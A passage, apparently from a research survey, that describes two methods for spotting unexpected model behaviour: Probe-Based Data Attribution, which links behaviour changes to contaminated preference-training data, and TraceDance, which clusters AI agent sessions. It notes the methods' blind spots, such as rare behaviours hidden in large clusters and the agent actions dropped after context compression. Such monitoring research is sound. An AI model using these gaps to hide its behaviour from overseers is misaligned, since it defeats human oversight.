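Some more recent work does look for unexpected behaviour by the model itself. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, for example, takes a random sample of real user prompts and a random sample of the examples used to train a model on people's preferences. For each prompt $i$, a vector $v_{\text{behaviour}}^{(i)}$ represents a change in the model's behaviour, and for each training example $j$, a vector $v_d^{(j)}$ represents that example. The method computes the similarity of every pair,

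$$S_{ij} = \cos\left(v_{\text{behaviour}}^{(i)},\, v_d^{(j)}\right),$$

and clusters the resulting matrix. A group of prompts and a group of training examples with high similarity suggest a behaviour and the data that may have caused it.

The vectors for the prompts represent changes in behaviour, so the subject of a prompt probably matters less than it does with ordinary text embeddings. Finding a cluster of contaminated training examples this way is useful because a developer can remove them. But the method needs the training data and access to the model's internals, and people still have to interpret the clusters. Two of the other patterns it found, changes in formatting and longer replies, probably affect many replies, so they are weak evidence that it could find behaviour that occurs in one reply in 1,000.

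*TraceDance* (2026) applies a Clio-style pipeline to sessions with AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. For each of 20,000 Claude Code and OpenClaw sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one short phrase for the subject area and another for the type of task. K-means then grouped each set of phrases into 20 clusters, which show what people used the agents for. To evaluate behaviour by type, the researchers used 28 families that they had defined in advance.

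Searching these sessions for unexpected behaviour would require a different facet question and many more clusters. A behaviour found in 0.1% of sessions would occur in 20 of them, while the average cluster contains 1,000 sessions. The model would also have to read each session to the end. When a session was so long that the software compressed its earlier content, *TraceDance* used only the part before the first compression. That part is probably enough to identify the task, but it leaves out everything the agent did afterwards.
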